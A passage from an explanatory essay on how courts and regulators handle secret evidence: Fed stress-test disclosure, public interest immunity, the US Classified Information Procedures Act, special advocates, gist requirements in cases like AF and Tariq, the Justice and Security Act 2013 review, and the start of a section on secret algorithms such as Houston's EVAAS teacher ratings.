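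The banks attacked the secrecy with an argument much like Citron's. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, describes the criticism that the models and scenarios are legislative rules that the Federal Reserve should have released for public comment. Trade associations sued over this in December 2024. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group writing with other trade bodies, told the Federal Reserve that the models have "the force and effect of law" and that due process requires disclosure.

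In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) invited comments on its stress test models, how it designs the hypothetical recessions and the scenarios for the 2026 test. The board voted six to one to invite them, and critics feared gamesmanship, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported in February that the final scenarios were substantially similar to the drafts. The board also kept the banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 while it collected feedback.

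It is too early to say whether publication will make the tests easier to game. But the central bank long treated secrecy as essential to the test and now thinks it can do without much of it, so other authorities that say they need secrecy should have to justify that claim. The case also suggests that opening a rule to comment favors large banks, which can pay economists to find every place where a model is too strict. The places where it is too lenient matter more to the taxpayers who may have to rescue a failed bank, but few of them will read the models.

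The proposal's timing would limit evasion without secrecy. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*, the Federal Reserve would publish each year's draft scenarios by 15 October but apply them to the banks' positions on 30 September. The stated purpose was to allow time for comments. If the Federal Reserve published the drafts only after 30 September, a bank would see the hypothetical recession too late to rearrange its loans, although it could still exploit any flaw that remained in the models from year to year. A tax authority could likewise publish its selection rules after everyone had filed their returns. Taxpayers could then contest the rules, but the authority would have to change them every year to stop people from using them to prepare the next return.

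## What have courts required before secret evidence may count?

A tax authority can publish its selection rule once returns have been filed, but an intelligence agency can rarely name an informant, who may be in danger for life. Courts have therefore had to decide whether a judge may rely on evidence that one side will never see. Many of the cases involve governments that want to detain, deport or restrict suspected terrorists without revealing how they learned about them.

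Four designs have emerged:

| Design | Who sees the secret evidence | Who may argue about it | If the government will not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion (public interest immunity, Britain) | The judge who rules on secrecy | Both sides argue over disclosure | If the judge upholds the secrecy, neither side may use it; if not, the government must concede the point |
| Substitution or dismissal (Classified Information Procedures Act, US) | The judge, and often defence lawyers with security clearance | Prosecution and defence, in a closed hearing | The jury gets a fair substitute, or the judge normally dismisses the charges |
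| Special advocates (Britain, Canada) | The judge and a security-cleared lawyer | That lawyer, who can no longer freely consult the person | The judge may rely on it, if the person knows enough of the case |
| Testing by the judge alone (Israel) | The judge | The government, with the judge questioning it for the detainee | The judge may rely on it, if the detainee knows the basic allegations |

### Exclusion

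Public interest immunity allows a British court to keep a document out of a case because disclosing it would harm the public. Lord Clarke set out the procedure in the UK Supreme Court's *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011). A minister signs a certificate explaining the harm. The judge, who may read the document in private, weighs that harm against the harm to justice of deciding the case without the document. Judges had to accept a minister's properly made objection until 1968, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that they must weigh the two interests themselves. A judge can also order limited disclosure, such as an extract, a summary, or numbered copies that lawyers must read in a particular room.

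If the judge upholds secrecy, neither side can use the document at trial. If she rejects it, the government must hand the document over or concede the issue. In a criminal case, prosecutors who will not disclose a document the defence needs have to drop the case.

The verdict therefore never rests on evidence that only one side has seen, but it may rest on too little evidence, or there may be no verdict at all. In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), a registered police informer sued the police for money he said they owed him for information. To decide the claim, the court would have had to investigate what he had told them and whether it had led to arrests. The Court of Appeal struck out the claim without deciding whether the police owed him the money, because a fair trial would have required exposing police secrets. Such cases seem to be rare, and this was the only one cited to the Supreme Court in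 *Al Rawi* in which secrecy had prevented a trial altogether.

### Substitution or dismissal

American prosecutors face a related problem when a defendant says he needs classified information to defend himself. Before 1980, a defendant could threaten to reveal secrets in open court, and the government might drop the case without knowing whether the judge would have let him. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act that year to settle such questions before trial.

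Suppose a former intelligence officer is on trial for hiding a payment he received from a foreign businessman, and says his agency approved it. He must first tell the prosecutors which classified information he expects to use. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether it is relevant and admissible. If it is, the prosecutors can offer a substitute, such as a summary or a written admission of the facts the information would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the officer "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

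If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges. The judge can choose a lesser remedy if that would be more just, such as dropping one charge or deciding the disputed point against the government. Prosecutors who insist on secrecy therefore risk losing the case, whereas in *Carnduff* the claimant lost because of the secrecy.

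The Act protects a defendant less before trial, when prosecutors must give him relevant documents. A judge who has heard only from the prosecutors can let them hand over summaries instead. The defence then cannot check what the summaries left out.

### Special advocates

In a closed material procedure, a British judge relies on evidence that one party never sees. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees that evidence and argues for the excluded party.

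The European Court of Human Rights encouraged this design in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996). Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal as a threat to national security, and withheld its secret material from both him and the court that reviewed his detention. The European court accepted that secrecy might be unavoidable but said he was still entitled to "a substantial measure of procedural justice". It pointed to Canada, where security-cleared lawyers had questioned witnesses in closed immigration hearings. Britain created special advocates in 1997 and later used them in terrorism cases. Canada adopted the British model in 2007, after its Supreme Court ruled that having only a judge examine the secret evidence gave too little protection.

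A special advocate tries to get more of the evidence disclosed and cross-examines the government's witnesses on whatever stays closed. After reading the closed evidence, he needs the court's permission to communicate with the person he is arguing for. He is not responsible to that person the way an ordinary lawyer is to a client.

### Testing by the judge alone

Israel's Minister of Defence can detain a person for up to six months at a time if he has reasonable cause to think security requires it. A judge must review the detention within 48 hours and then at least every three months. If disclosure might harm security, the judge may read the evidence without the detainee or his lawyer present. The statute does not require the judge to weigh that harm against the detainee's interest in answering the evidence.

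Israel's Supreme Court has told judges to examine secret evidence from the detainee's point of view. One justice wrote that the court must become a "temporary defense attorney". In a 1998 case, the Supreme Court held that a military judge had to assess whether informants' information was credible and demand explanations from the security services, but did not have to question the informants himself.

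In the published decisions, the Supreme Court has often read the secret file, found it convincing and dismissed the petition. Some cases end in a compromise. In one from 2009, after the justices commented on the classified material, the government's lawyer announced that the government would not extend the man's detention unless new material appeared, and the detainee withdrew his petition.

### How the designs compare

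*Secret Evidence and the Due Process of Terrorist Detentions* (Barak-Erez and Waxman, 2009) compares special advocates with the Israeli method by how far each lets the detainee take part, helps the judge find the truth, and restrains the security services over time.

Special advocates seem better at letting the excluded person take part, because someone in the closed hearing is on his side. But he may not know what the advocate is arguing, and Barak-Erez and Waxman concede that this is a very shallow form of participation.

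On accuracy, they find that each country mostly trusts the method its courts are used to. Israeli judges emphasise getting the facts right and believe an active judge can do it, while British and Canadian lawyers expect the truth to come out when two sides argue. Before 2007, Canadian judges had tried to test secret evidence themselves. Canada's Supreme Court praised their efforts but thought the judges could not be sure they had all the relevant facts. They had no power to investigate, and the person who might have supplied the missing facts did not know the case against them.

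The Israeli method may have an advantage that builds as judges see more cases. Only the six district court presidents and the Supreme Court, which has at most 15 justices, review these detentions, so the same few judges read many files and can learn when to doubt the security services, though they may also come to trust those services too much. A special advocate thinks mainly about one person's case but is freer than a judge to try a bold argument, such as that the evidence came from torture.

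Barak-Erez and Waxman draw on statutes, judgments and testimony to Parliament, and acknowledge that nobody has studied the Israeli decisions thoroughly. Their article is therefore more reliable on what each design is meant to achieve than on how often it prevents a mistake.

They also warn that an extra safeguard can become an excuse for telling the detainee less. The British government argued that a suspect with a special advocate might not need to know even the outline of the case. Israel's Chief Justice relied on the care judges take with secret evidence when she upheld the law allowing it. In Canada, special advocates may have had the opposite effect. The government declassified some evidence after they arrived, perhaps because it expected them to force its disclosure anyway.

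### Enough to give effective instructions

All the countries that Barak-Erez and Waxman examined accept, at least in principle, that a person facing closed evidence must receive a gist, a summary that allows him to answer it. This idea is older than modern terrorism law. In 1970 Lord Denning held that Britain's Gaming Board, which licensed casinos, could protect its sources but had to tell applicants enough about its objections for them to reply.

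Control orders, which the British government could impose from 2005, tested this principle. They restricted the movements and contacts of people whom the government suspected of terrorism but could not prosecute or deport. The strictest orders were close to house arrest. In 2007 the House of Lords ruled that a hearing on a control order had to be fair, but the judges' opinions left it unclear whether the suspect must always learn the essence of the case against him. Some courts concluded that he did not have to if the judge was sure he could have no answer to it. Lawyers called this the "makes no difference" principle.

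In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It held that a special advocate could not usefully do his job unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give him effective instructions. Four months later, nine judges of the House of Lords applied this rule to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009).

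Under this test, the government may keep its sources and even all of the underlying evidence secret if the allegation is specific enough for the suspect to answer. But the hearing is unfair if the suspect hears only general assertions and the decision depends "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material. This is true however strong the closed material is. In one of the European cases, the British tribunal had said that its secret evidence could not have an innocent explanation, and the court still found the hearing unfair.

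The government told AE, an Iraqi and one of the men in *AF*, that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain. Without knowing where and when the training was supposed to have happened, he could do little more than deny it, so the allegation fails the test.

The European court gave an example that meets its requirement, in which the government says that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. If the dates are 3 to 20 May, he might produce a hospital record showing that he was having an operation in another country, or explain that he had gone to the camp to look for his brother. His special advocate can take either answer to the closed hearing, and neither the man nor his own lawyers need to learn who reported him.

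The same precision can expose the source. If only one outsider visited the camp that May, the suspect would know from the dates who had informed on him. Lord Hope accepted that the government would sometimes be unable to disclose the details without revealing their source, and that control orders might be unsustainable if this happened often.

Even then, nobody can force the government to disclose the details. But if it refuses, the judge can bar it from relying on the evidence or remove the allegation from the case, and must quash the order if it cannot be justified without them. Baroness Hale, who had proposed this solution in 2007, said that authorities under pressure often find they can disclose more than they first thought. After *AF*, according to Barak-Erez and Waxman, the government revoked at least two control orders, and a court released a third person. The press reported that the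 government could not justify the two orders without revealing secrets.

### When the judge is sure there is no answer

Lord Hoffmann thought the European court was wrong, although he agreed that Britain had to follow its ruling. He wrote that most lawyers have heard of a seemingly unanswerable case that collapsed, but they also know how rarely that happens. If evidence looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal, he argued, usually nobody refutes it. He added that no procedure can remove every risk of error, and that a system that freed a thousand guilty men to avoid convicting one innocent man might not protect the public.

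Lord Justice Sedley had already argued the opposite in the Court of Appeal. He called it "seductively easy" to believe that a case has no answer after hearing only one side of it. He thought nearly all practising lawyers had watched apparently cast-iron evidence fall apart after ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination. A judge can never know what difference disclosure would have made.

Both could be right about the facts. Suppose that 100 closed cases look unanswerable and that five of the suspects have a good answer. Good answers are then rare, as Hoffmann said, but the judge cannot tell which suspects have them. Hoffmann's confidence comes largely from ordinary trials, in which each side prepares its evidence expecting the other to attack it. An official who expects no such attack may check less carefully, so good answers could be more common in closed cases than in ordinary trials.

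Lord Phillips took a middle position. A judge deciding on a control order had to find only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and he believed that some secret evidence would establish these whatever the suspect said. He did not think the "makes no difference" principle would have caused many injustices. But because the threshold was so low, a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up might also be enough for an order, and he considered it unsatisfactory to rely on a judge to tell the two kinds of case apart. He was also concerned that the suspect, his family and his friends would feel resentment if nobody explained the grounds, which is a reason to disclose them even if judges never make mistakes.

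### When liberty is not at stake

The gist requirement had limits. In 2006 the Home Office suspended Kashif Tariq, a British immigration officer, and withdrew his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin on suspicion of planning terrorist attacks. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Rules allowing closed procedure in employment cases do not breach fair trial* (2011), the arrests concerned the suspected plot against transatlantic airliners, and nobody suggested that Tariq was involved. The Home Office feared that the suspects might pressure him to abuse his position. Tariq claimed that the Home Office had discriminated against him because he shared the suspects' religion and ethnic origin.

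In *Home Office v Tariq*, an employment tribunal ordered a closed material procedure, as the legislation allowed. The Court of Appeal accepted the procedure but declared that Tariq, the claimant, was entitled to the gist of the allegations (Daniel Barnett Employment Law, 2011). The Home Office appealed against that declaration, and in 2011 a majority of the UK Supreme Court upheld the closed procedure and ruled that the right to a fair trial did not automatically entitle him to a gist. Brightmine's *Closed material procedure*, a note on the case for employers, summarises the rule as giving claimants no right to a gist where their liberty is not involved.

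The majority's distinction has some force, since a control order could confine a man to his home for most of the day, while Tariq was asking for compensation. But William Greene had only his career at stake, and Chief Justice Warren still thought Greene needed to see the evidence. Lord Denning had also required the Gaming Board to state its objections in a case about a casino licence, which is not a matter of liberty either.

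*Tariq* also makes discrimination harder to expose. The Home Office may have treated this officer fairly if it had a secret reason to worry about him in particular, but otherwise it may have distrusted him only because he was Muslim and because of who his relatives were. Without a gist, Tariq could not tell his advocate how to find out which had happened.

### Damages claims in Britain

The Supreme Court decided *Al Rawi* on the same day as *Tariq*. The claimants alleged that the Security Service and other British agencies had been complicit in their detention and ill-treatment at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. The government said it had as many as 250,000 relevant documents and might have to consider public interest immunity for 140,000 of them, which could take three years. It asked instead for a closed procedure, with a secret defence and a partly secret judgment. No statute provided for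 such a procedure in an ordinary claim for damages. The parties settled before the hearing, but the court still decided whether a closed procedure could be ordered without a statute, because the question was important.

Jonathan Crow, for the government, argued that a judge who sees everything is more likely to reach the right result than one who never sees the secret documents. Under public interest immunity, he said, the government might have a complete defence but be unable to use it, and would then have to pay people to whom it owed nothing. Lord Clarke found considerable force in this argument.

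Lord Kerr called the argument "deceptively attractive". It assumes that more evidence always puts a judge in a better position, he wrote, but evidence that nobody can challenge may mislead her. The government would also have considerable control over which documents she saw and how it presented them. Under public interest immunity, the government has a reason not to claim too much secrecy, since it cannot rely on anything it withholds. In a closed procedure, it could claim that everything was secret and still rely on all of it.

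Much depends on what the secret evidence is about. Crow's argument is strong for a cable between two officials, which may settle whether Britain knew of a prisoner's transfer, because the prisoner could probably add nothing. An informant's account of whom the prisoner met in Kabul is different, because the prisoner was there or may be able to prove he was elsewhere. Lord Dyson accepted that a special advocate sometimes loses little by not consulting the claimant, but pointed out that the judge may be unable to tell when.

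Dyson, whose reasoning Hope and Kerr adopted, held that a party's right to know and answer the opposing evidence was too fundamental for judges to remove without Parliament's authority. He also saw that a closed procedure would tend to favour the government, because only the government would know whether the documents helped its case, and so whether to ask for such a procedure.

Lord Mance and Lady Hale would have allowed an exception if the claimant agreed to a closed hearing and the court would otherwise have to strike out the claim. The informer in *Carnduff* could then have chosen between a closed trial and no trial. Kerr had misgivings about consent given under threat of losing the claim.

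Parliament then supplied the authority the court had said was missing. The Justice and Security Act 2013 allows closed material procedures in civil cases in the higher courts, including claims for damages. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure is in the interests of "the fair and effective administration of justice". A minister who applies for one must first consider claiming public interest immunity, which remains available. The judge must keep the decision under review and can revoke it.

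Once the procedure is in place, the judge must let the government withhold any material whose disclosure would damage national security. She must consider ordering a summary for the other party, but it may not contain damaging material either. The Act also provides that it does not require a court to breach the right to a fair trial, so a claimant is entitled to a gist if that right demands one. After *Tariq*, a claimant suing for money cannot be certain that it does, so he could lose because of an allegation he never hears.

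### Residence, property and a wind farm

The EU's Court of Justice applied the minimum beyond cases of detention and control orders. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for 15 years and had a British wife and eight children. In 2005, while he was in Algeria, the Home Secretary barred him on public security grounds from returning. A British tribunal dismissed his appeal, mostly for reasons in a closed judgment.

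In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice distinguished the grounds for a decision from the evidence for them. National security can justify withholding evidence, because disclosure may endanger informants or reveal methods of investigation. But a member state that excludes an EU citizen must always tell that person the essence of the grounds. It must also prove to a court that disclosure would harm security. If it cannot, and still refuses to disclose, the court must judge the decision on the disclosed material alone. Britain has since left the EU, but the ruling still binds the remaining members.

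Six weeks later the same court decided the second case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The United Nations had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda in 2001, and the EU had frozen his assets. In 2008 the court annulled the measure because the EU had given him no chance to answer. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen.

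In this second ruling, *Kadi II*, the court found most of the reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he had answered them with detailed denials. It still ruled for him because the EU authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations. They had to show that at least one reason was well founded, and he did not have to prove his innocence. EU law therefore requires more than a gist. A precise allegation about a training camp in May might be a sufficient gist, but the government would still have to give the court some reason to believe it.

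American law treats classified and unclassified evidence differently. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near US Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered the company to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects, and neither he nor CFIUS showed Ralls the evidence behind the orders.

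In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied the *Mathews* factors and held that Ralls had lost its property without due process. It said the government should have notified Ralls of the proposed action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Hesai won on the same principle in 2026.

American courts have sometimes required more. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that a man seeking exemption from military service as a conscientious objector was entitled to a fair summary of the government's secret report on him. In 1995 a federal appeals court barred immigration officials from using undisclosed classified information to deny two foreigners legal status. It agreed with the trial judge that few procedures would be more likely to produce mistakes.

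The *Ralls* rule may still give a company more documents than a British suspect receives, since the gist he is given can be a few sentences long. But if the government's only evidence were an intercepted message suggesting that Ralls would use its turbines to watch naval aircraft, the *Ralls* rule would let the government classify the message and give the company nothing to answer. The European rules would let the government keep the message secret but require it to reveal the suspicion. Ralls might then reply that the turbines carry no cameras and invite the Navy to inspect them.

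## Do special advocates make closed hearings fair?

A person who receives a gist of the secret evidence can answer what the gist contains, but a special advocate must answer the rest. The British record suggests that special advocates make closed hearings less unfair, but still not fair. They can do a lot with the government's own documents, but much less when the answer depends on details of the represented person's life.

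Much of the evidence comes from the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure under the Justice* (2022), in which Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the first five years of the Justice and Security Act 2013. The Act extended closed procedures to ordinary civil claims. Ouseley's terms of reference covered how the procedure worked, not whether it should exist.

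The first difficulty was trust. The government's chief legal advisers appoint special advocates, and Chamberlain (2026) recalls in the High Court judgment *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that some suspected terrorists in the early 2000s refused to deal with them at all. After a parliamentary committee's report in 2005, the government let the excluded person choose from a list of security-cleared lawyers, and nearly everyone now does. In 2006 it also set up a support office to deliver closed papers and handle correspondence. Its staff work for the Government Legal Department, whose other lawyers represent the opposing ministers, so the two groups have to stay apart.

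### What the advocate cannot ask

Once a special advocate has read the closed evidence, the excluded person can still write to her, but she needs permission to reply or to ask him anything.

Suppose the government cancels a man's passport because an informant says he met an extremist recruiter in a Birmingham café on the evening of 14 March two years ago. The government tells him only the gist of the allegation, which is that he met extremists that spring. Records from a Leeds hospital prove that he was working a night shift there on 14 March.

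When the special advocate first meets the man whose interests she represents, she does not know which day matters, so she can only ask about the spring in general. He says that he works shifts and knows no extremists. After she reads the informant's report, asking him where he was on 14 March would settle the matter, but it would also tell him the date of the supposed meeting and perhaps who reported it. If the judge refuses her permission to ask, she can still argue that the report comes from one source and that nobody has checked it, but she cannot tell the judge that he was in Leeds that day, because she does not know it.

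A careful advocate might ask for his work rota for the whole year to avoid revealing the date. This could work if the government accepts that the request reveals nothing secret and the hospital still has the rota. Other answers are harder to find by asking broad questions. Lui (2024), in *A limited case for the closed material procedure*, quotes another scholar's example of an informant who has a grudge against the excluded person. The advocate cannot name the informant, so she may never learn of the grudge.

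Since 2016 advocates have been able to send their requests directly to the government's side, which can agree to them without involving the judge. For some confidential messages, a government team outside the litigation does the security check. The advocates told Ouseley that clearance for routine messages often took longer than ministers' 24-hour target. Advocates may also call witnesses, but he found only one case in which they had called experts, and none in which a non-expert witness had testified for a claimant in a closed hearing.

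The restriction does less harm when the dispute is about what officials knew or did. An advocate who finds that a minister ignored an important report can point this out without the claimant's help.

### The record in numbers

To use a closed procedure under the 2013 Act, a party applies to the court for an order called a declaration. Government figures show 54 applications in the first five years. Ouseley's own list, which does not match them perfectly, has 52 cases:

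- 17 claims for damages in England and Wales, 16 of them about British actions abroad, such as alleged involvement in the mistreatment of prisoners;
- 21 judicial reviews, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, including 11 about passports and travel documents;
- 13 cases in Northern Ireland, many of them about informants in paramilitary groups;
- one family case.

Ouseley reports 19 judicial reviews, but the ones he describes add up to 21, the number needed to reach the total of 52.

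The latest figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026).

| | June 2013 to June 2018 | June 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 13 |
| Declarations | Courts granted most applications | 16, including 7 on earlier applications |
| Declarations revoked | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes | All but one of the damages claims settled; none went to trial | 5 closed and 6 open final judgments on the substance of cases |

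Ministers made all 13 recent applications. The ministry attributes one to somebody other than a Secretary of State, but that person was the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who is also a minister. Eleven of the applications concerned Afghans seeking to move to Britain or bring relatives there. The ministry lists eight of those 11 as concluded but does not say who won.

Judges have to keep declarations under review, but none revoked one in either period, and in 2024–25 nobody asked them to. Ouseley suggests that the prospect of a review may have influenced how both sides handled disclosure beforehand. The lack of revocations may also mean that it is very hard to persuade a judge to end a closed procedure she has allowed.

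The procedure is slow. In one Northern Irish claim for wrongful arrest, the police applied for a declaration in January 2016, the judge ruled on disclosure in 2021, and the case ended in 2025 with the claims dismissed.

Ouseley concluded that the Act was working as Parliament intended and had helped claimants as well as the government. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, for example, challenged the government's decision to keep licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials acted properly, and in Ouseley's view the campaigners won in the Court of Appeal only because closed documents rebutted that presumption. Without a closed procedure, public interest immunity would almost certainly have kept those documents out of the case.

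### Settling without the advocate

Ministers had wanted closed procedures partly so they could fight damages claims instead of paying people whose allegations might be false. The special advocates argued that so many settlements meant the Act had failed to achieve this. Ouseley replied that nobody could know what would have happened without the Act, and that the parties now knew more when they settled.

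That is true of the government but hardly of the claimant, who must decide whether to accept an offer without seeing the closed evidence. Suppose a former prisoner claims £1 million, and his lawyers think the open evidence gives him a 30% chance of winning, which makes the claim worth about £300,000. A secret cable would raise his chance to 70% and the value to £700,000. The government has read the cable and offers £400,000. His lawyers would probably tell him to accept. His special advocate knows the offer is poor, but she takes no part in the talks.

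The advocates said the government sometimes stopped them from sending claimants' lawyers their views on the closed case, especially when those views were optimistic. Ouseley also noticed that settlements tended to come after the court had dealt with disclosure but before the government had handed anything over. A claimant may therefore settle without seeing documents that the judge would have let him read.

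Ouseley recommended that special advocates attend settlement talks if the claimant's lawyers want them there, so that the advocates can tell the government privately when it is presenting the closed case unfairly. The government refused, saying that the talks dealt with open matters and that an advocate who had read secret papers might give something away in an ordinary meeting room. Ouseley had seen no evidence that any special advocate had ever disclosed secrets by accident. The refusal keeps special advocates out of settlement talks, which is where nearly all the damages claims ended.

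### The review and the refusal to work

The special advocates published their submissions to Ouseley, but the government did not publish its own. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), the government proposed that claimants' lawyers should have no role in choosing the advocate. Ouseley saw no reason to discourage their involvement.

Ouseley found the advocates' complaints about support largely justified. Training had almost stopped during the five years, and advocates in Northern Ireland had to make appointments to read papers at remote government sites. In 2012 ministers had promised a searchable database of closed judgments so that advocates could find earlier rulings, but it had fallen out of use. No advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used the library of paper copies at the Royal Courts of Justice in London. Ouseley doubted that the lack of a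 working database had given the government much advantage, since its lawyers didn't have one either.

He made 20 recommendations in November 2022. The government's response came on 29 May 2024.

| Recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Let advocates add their own grounds of challenge, based on the closed evidence | Accepted, subject to the committee that makes court rules |
| Recognise in the rules that advocates and the government can agree on messages without going to the judge | Accepted, subject to the same committee |
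| Create a database summarising closed judgments | Accepted, with a second database of full judgments |
| Improve advocates' staffing, premises and training | Accepted; work had begun on finding an office in Northern Ireland |
| Let advocates attend settlement talks | Refused |
| Let courts add a defendant whose name is secret | Refused as unnecessary, because courts already have the power |
| Require written statements from closed witnesses in Northern Ireland well before the hearing | Refused as too disruptive to other litigation |
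| Check whether an advocate's past cases create a risk of leaks, but not for every appointment | The government insisted on checking every appointment |

By then most of the advocates had lost patience. On 15 April 2024, 25 of them, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they would keep their existing cases but could not in good conscience take new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. A colleague who had made the same decision six months earlier wrote in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) that some unfairness is unavoidable in a closed hearing, but poor support adds to it. He wanted the government to carry out Ouseley's recommendations, not just reply to them.

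It is unclear whether the refusal has formally ended. At least two advocates accepted a new case within weeks of the government's response, though they may not have been among the 25. Courts granted 16 declarations in the following year, so the refusal did not halt the system.

### The papers in the safe

One of those two advocates was Rachel Toney. She and a colleague represent the interests of Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States has held at Guantánamo Bay for nearly 20 years. He is suing the British government, alleging that its intelligence agencies supplied questions for CIA interrogators who were torturing him. Toney had also been a special advocate for Abu Zubaydah, who made similar allegations and settled in July 2025. She still had closed files from his case, although she had twice asked the support office to take files back.

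In November and December, Toney used the files to argue that the government was searching too narrowly for documents about al-Libi, and the judge ruled in her favour. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) then pressed for the files. Toney proposed to keep them until a hearing on 23 February 2026 and said she might ask the judge to decide. In response, an SIS lawyer raised the possibility of reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

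At 14:08 on 20 January, a government security officer emailed her to say that staff would collect the papers that day. She replied 23 minutes later that they could not take her notes and should come when she was there, but he had already left and did not see the message. Staff at her chambers let in the group, which included a member of the legal team defending the government against al-Libi. They searched her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

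Chamberlain held that this was not an unlawful entry, because her chambers had admitted the group. He also declined to find that SIS had an improper purpose. Its urgency came directly from Toney's use of the files, but it believed that the rules did not allow her to use them, and it had a general security reason to object. He still criticised the government on five counts:

- The agencies, and to a lesser extent the government's lawyers, suspected Toney of misconduct without any basis.
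- Security staff believed that they could take an advocate's own notes whenever they liked.
- The group came in a needless hurry, without her and with a member of the opposing team, and the support office did not resist.
- Nobody gave enough thought to protecting confidential material, such as messages from al-Libi's lawyers.
- Nobody considered that her safe also held papers from other work, some of which the group briefly removed.

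No government lawyer read the papers, and the government returned them in February under an order it had agreed to. Its most senior lawyer apologised for "a collective failure". In June Chamberlain chose to wait for the government to file new rules for handling advocates' papers before deciding whether the court should do anything more.

He also ruled that an advocate needs permission from the court or the party that supplied closed documents to use them in another case. Ordinary solicitors face the same restriction, so the rule is reasonable. But knowledge of earlier cases is one of the few advantages a special advocate has. Al-Libi could not have known that the government had taken a different approach to disclosure in Zubaydah's case, because he had seen neither file. If the government's checks on past cases keep experienced advocates out of similar ones, fewer people will be able to compare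 them.

### When closed evidence helps the excluded person

Lui asks whether any closed procedure can be justified if the usual objections to it are sound. Like Lord Kerr in *Al Rawi*, Lui doubts that a judge who sees more evidence will always decide better, because an informant may have a grudge that nobody in the closed hearing knows about.

Lui defends a closed procedure only when the material clearly helps the excluded person and the court could not otherwise consider it. If the court excludes such material, nobody can use it for him. In a closed hearing, his advocate can try to use it, so he is no worse off and may win. The public would not have seen the material in either case.

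The arms sales case fits this argument well, and Ouseley's review supports its assumption that the realistic alternative is to exclude the evidence. He thought courts had very rarely, if ever, ordered disclosure of national security material under public interest immunity. But the argument justifies only a small part of what the Act allows. Suppose an intelligence officer sent a cable with questions for a prisoner and added that he was worried about the man's treatment. The prisoner's advocate would cite it as proof that the officer knew about the abuse, while the government would cite it as proof that he objected. The cable does not clearly help the prisoner, so it fails Lui's first condition.

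Parliament's main aim was to let the government rely on secret evidence in its own defence, a use that Lui does not justify. The official figures do not show whom the evidence helped, so nobody can count the cases that would qualify. The judge may not know at the start either, because she grants the declaration after seeing only a selection of the documents. Lui therefore wants her to keep checking throughout the case and stop the closed procedure as soon as either condition fails. Judges can already revoke declarations under a looser test, but the official figures show no sign that they do.

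### Mistakes that nobody can report

Ouseley read closed judgments as well as open ones and found no sign that judges were relaxing the burden or standard of proof. But judges can address only the answers that somebody gave them. In the passport case, the judge might write in the closed judgment that the informant seemed credible and that the advocate had tested his account thoroughly. The judgment would not mention the hospital rota, and the man would not know that the rota could have won him the case.

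None of the ordinary lawyers who represent claimants in England and Wales responded to Ouseley's call for evidence, and he several times took their silence as a reason to doubt that a problem was serious. That inference is fair on questions such as delays in legal aid. But these lawyers could not have told him whether the government had overstated its closed case in settlement talks, because they, like their clients, had never seen that case.

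Some of these mistakes could come to light later. One respondent to Ouseley proposed that judges review closed judgments about every ten years and publish any that could no longer harm national security. The man could then read the date and produce his rota, if the hospital had kept it. Ouseley opposed the idea, partly because people might try to reopen their cases, and he thought the benefit would be marginal. Yet trying to reopen a case is one of the few ways to discover that a closed hearing reached the wrong result. The Government Legal Department wants every closed judgment kept permanently, so a later government could still publish them.

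## How have courts treated secret algorithms?

In a closed hearing, the hidden evidence is usually something a person said or wrote, but in other cases it is a program. The company that makes the program may keep it secret for fear that competitors will copy it, or the police may do so for fear that criminals will learn to evade it. Courts rarely appoint a special advocate in these disputes. The person affected asks to see how the program works, and a judge decides whether the hearing can be fair without that information.

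### Teachers who could not check their scores

In 2011 Houston's school district began rating its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* explains that EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the Texas average. Dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index that placed each teacher in one of five categories. A teacher at −2.01 fell into the lowest category and a teacher at −1.99 into the one above, although the union's expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

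The district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept the code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district never checked the scores, and it admitted that a teacher could not recalculate her own. The union's expert could not recalculate the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. If somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying SAS to analyse the whole district again, which might change everyone else's score.

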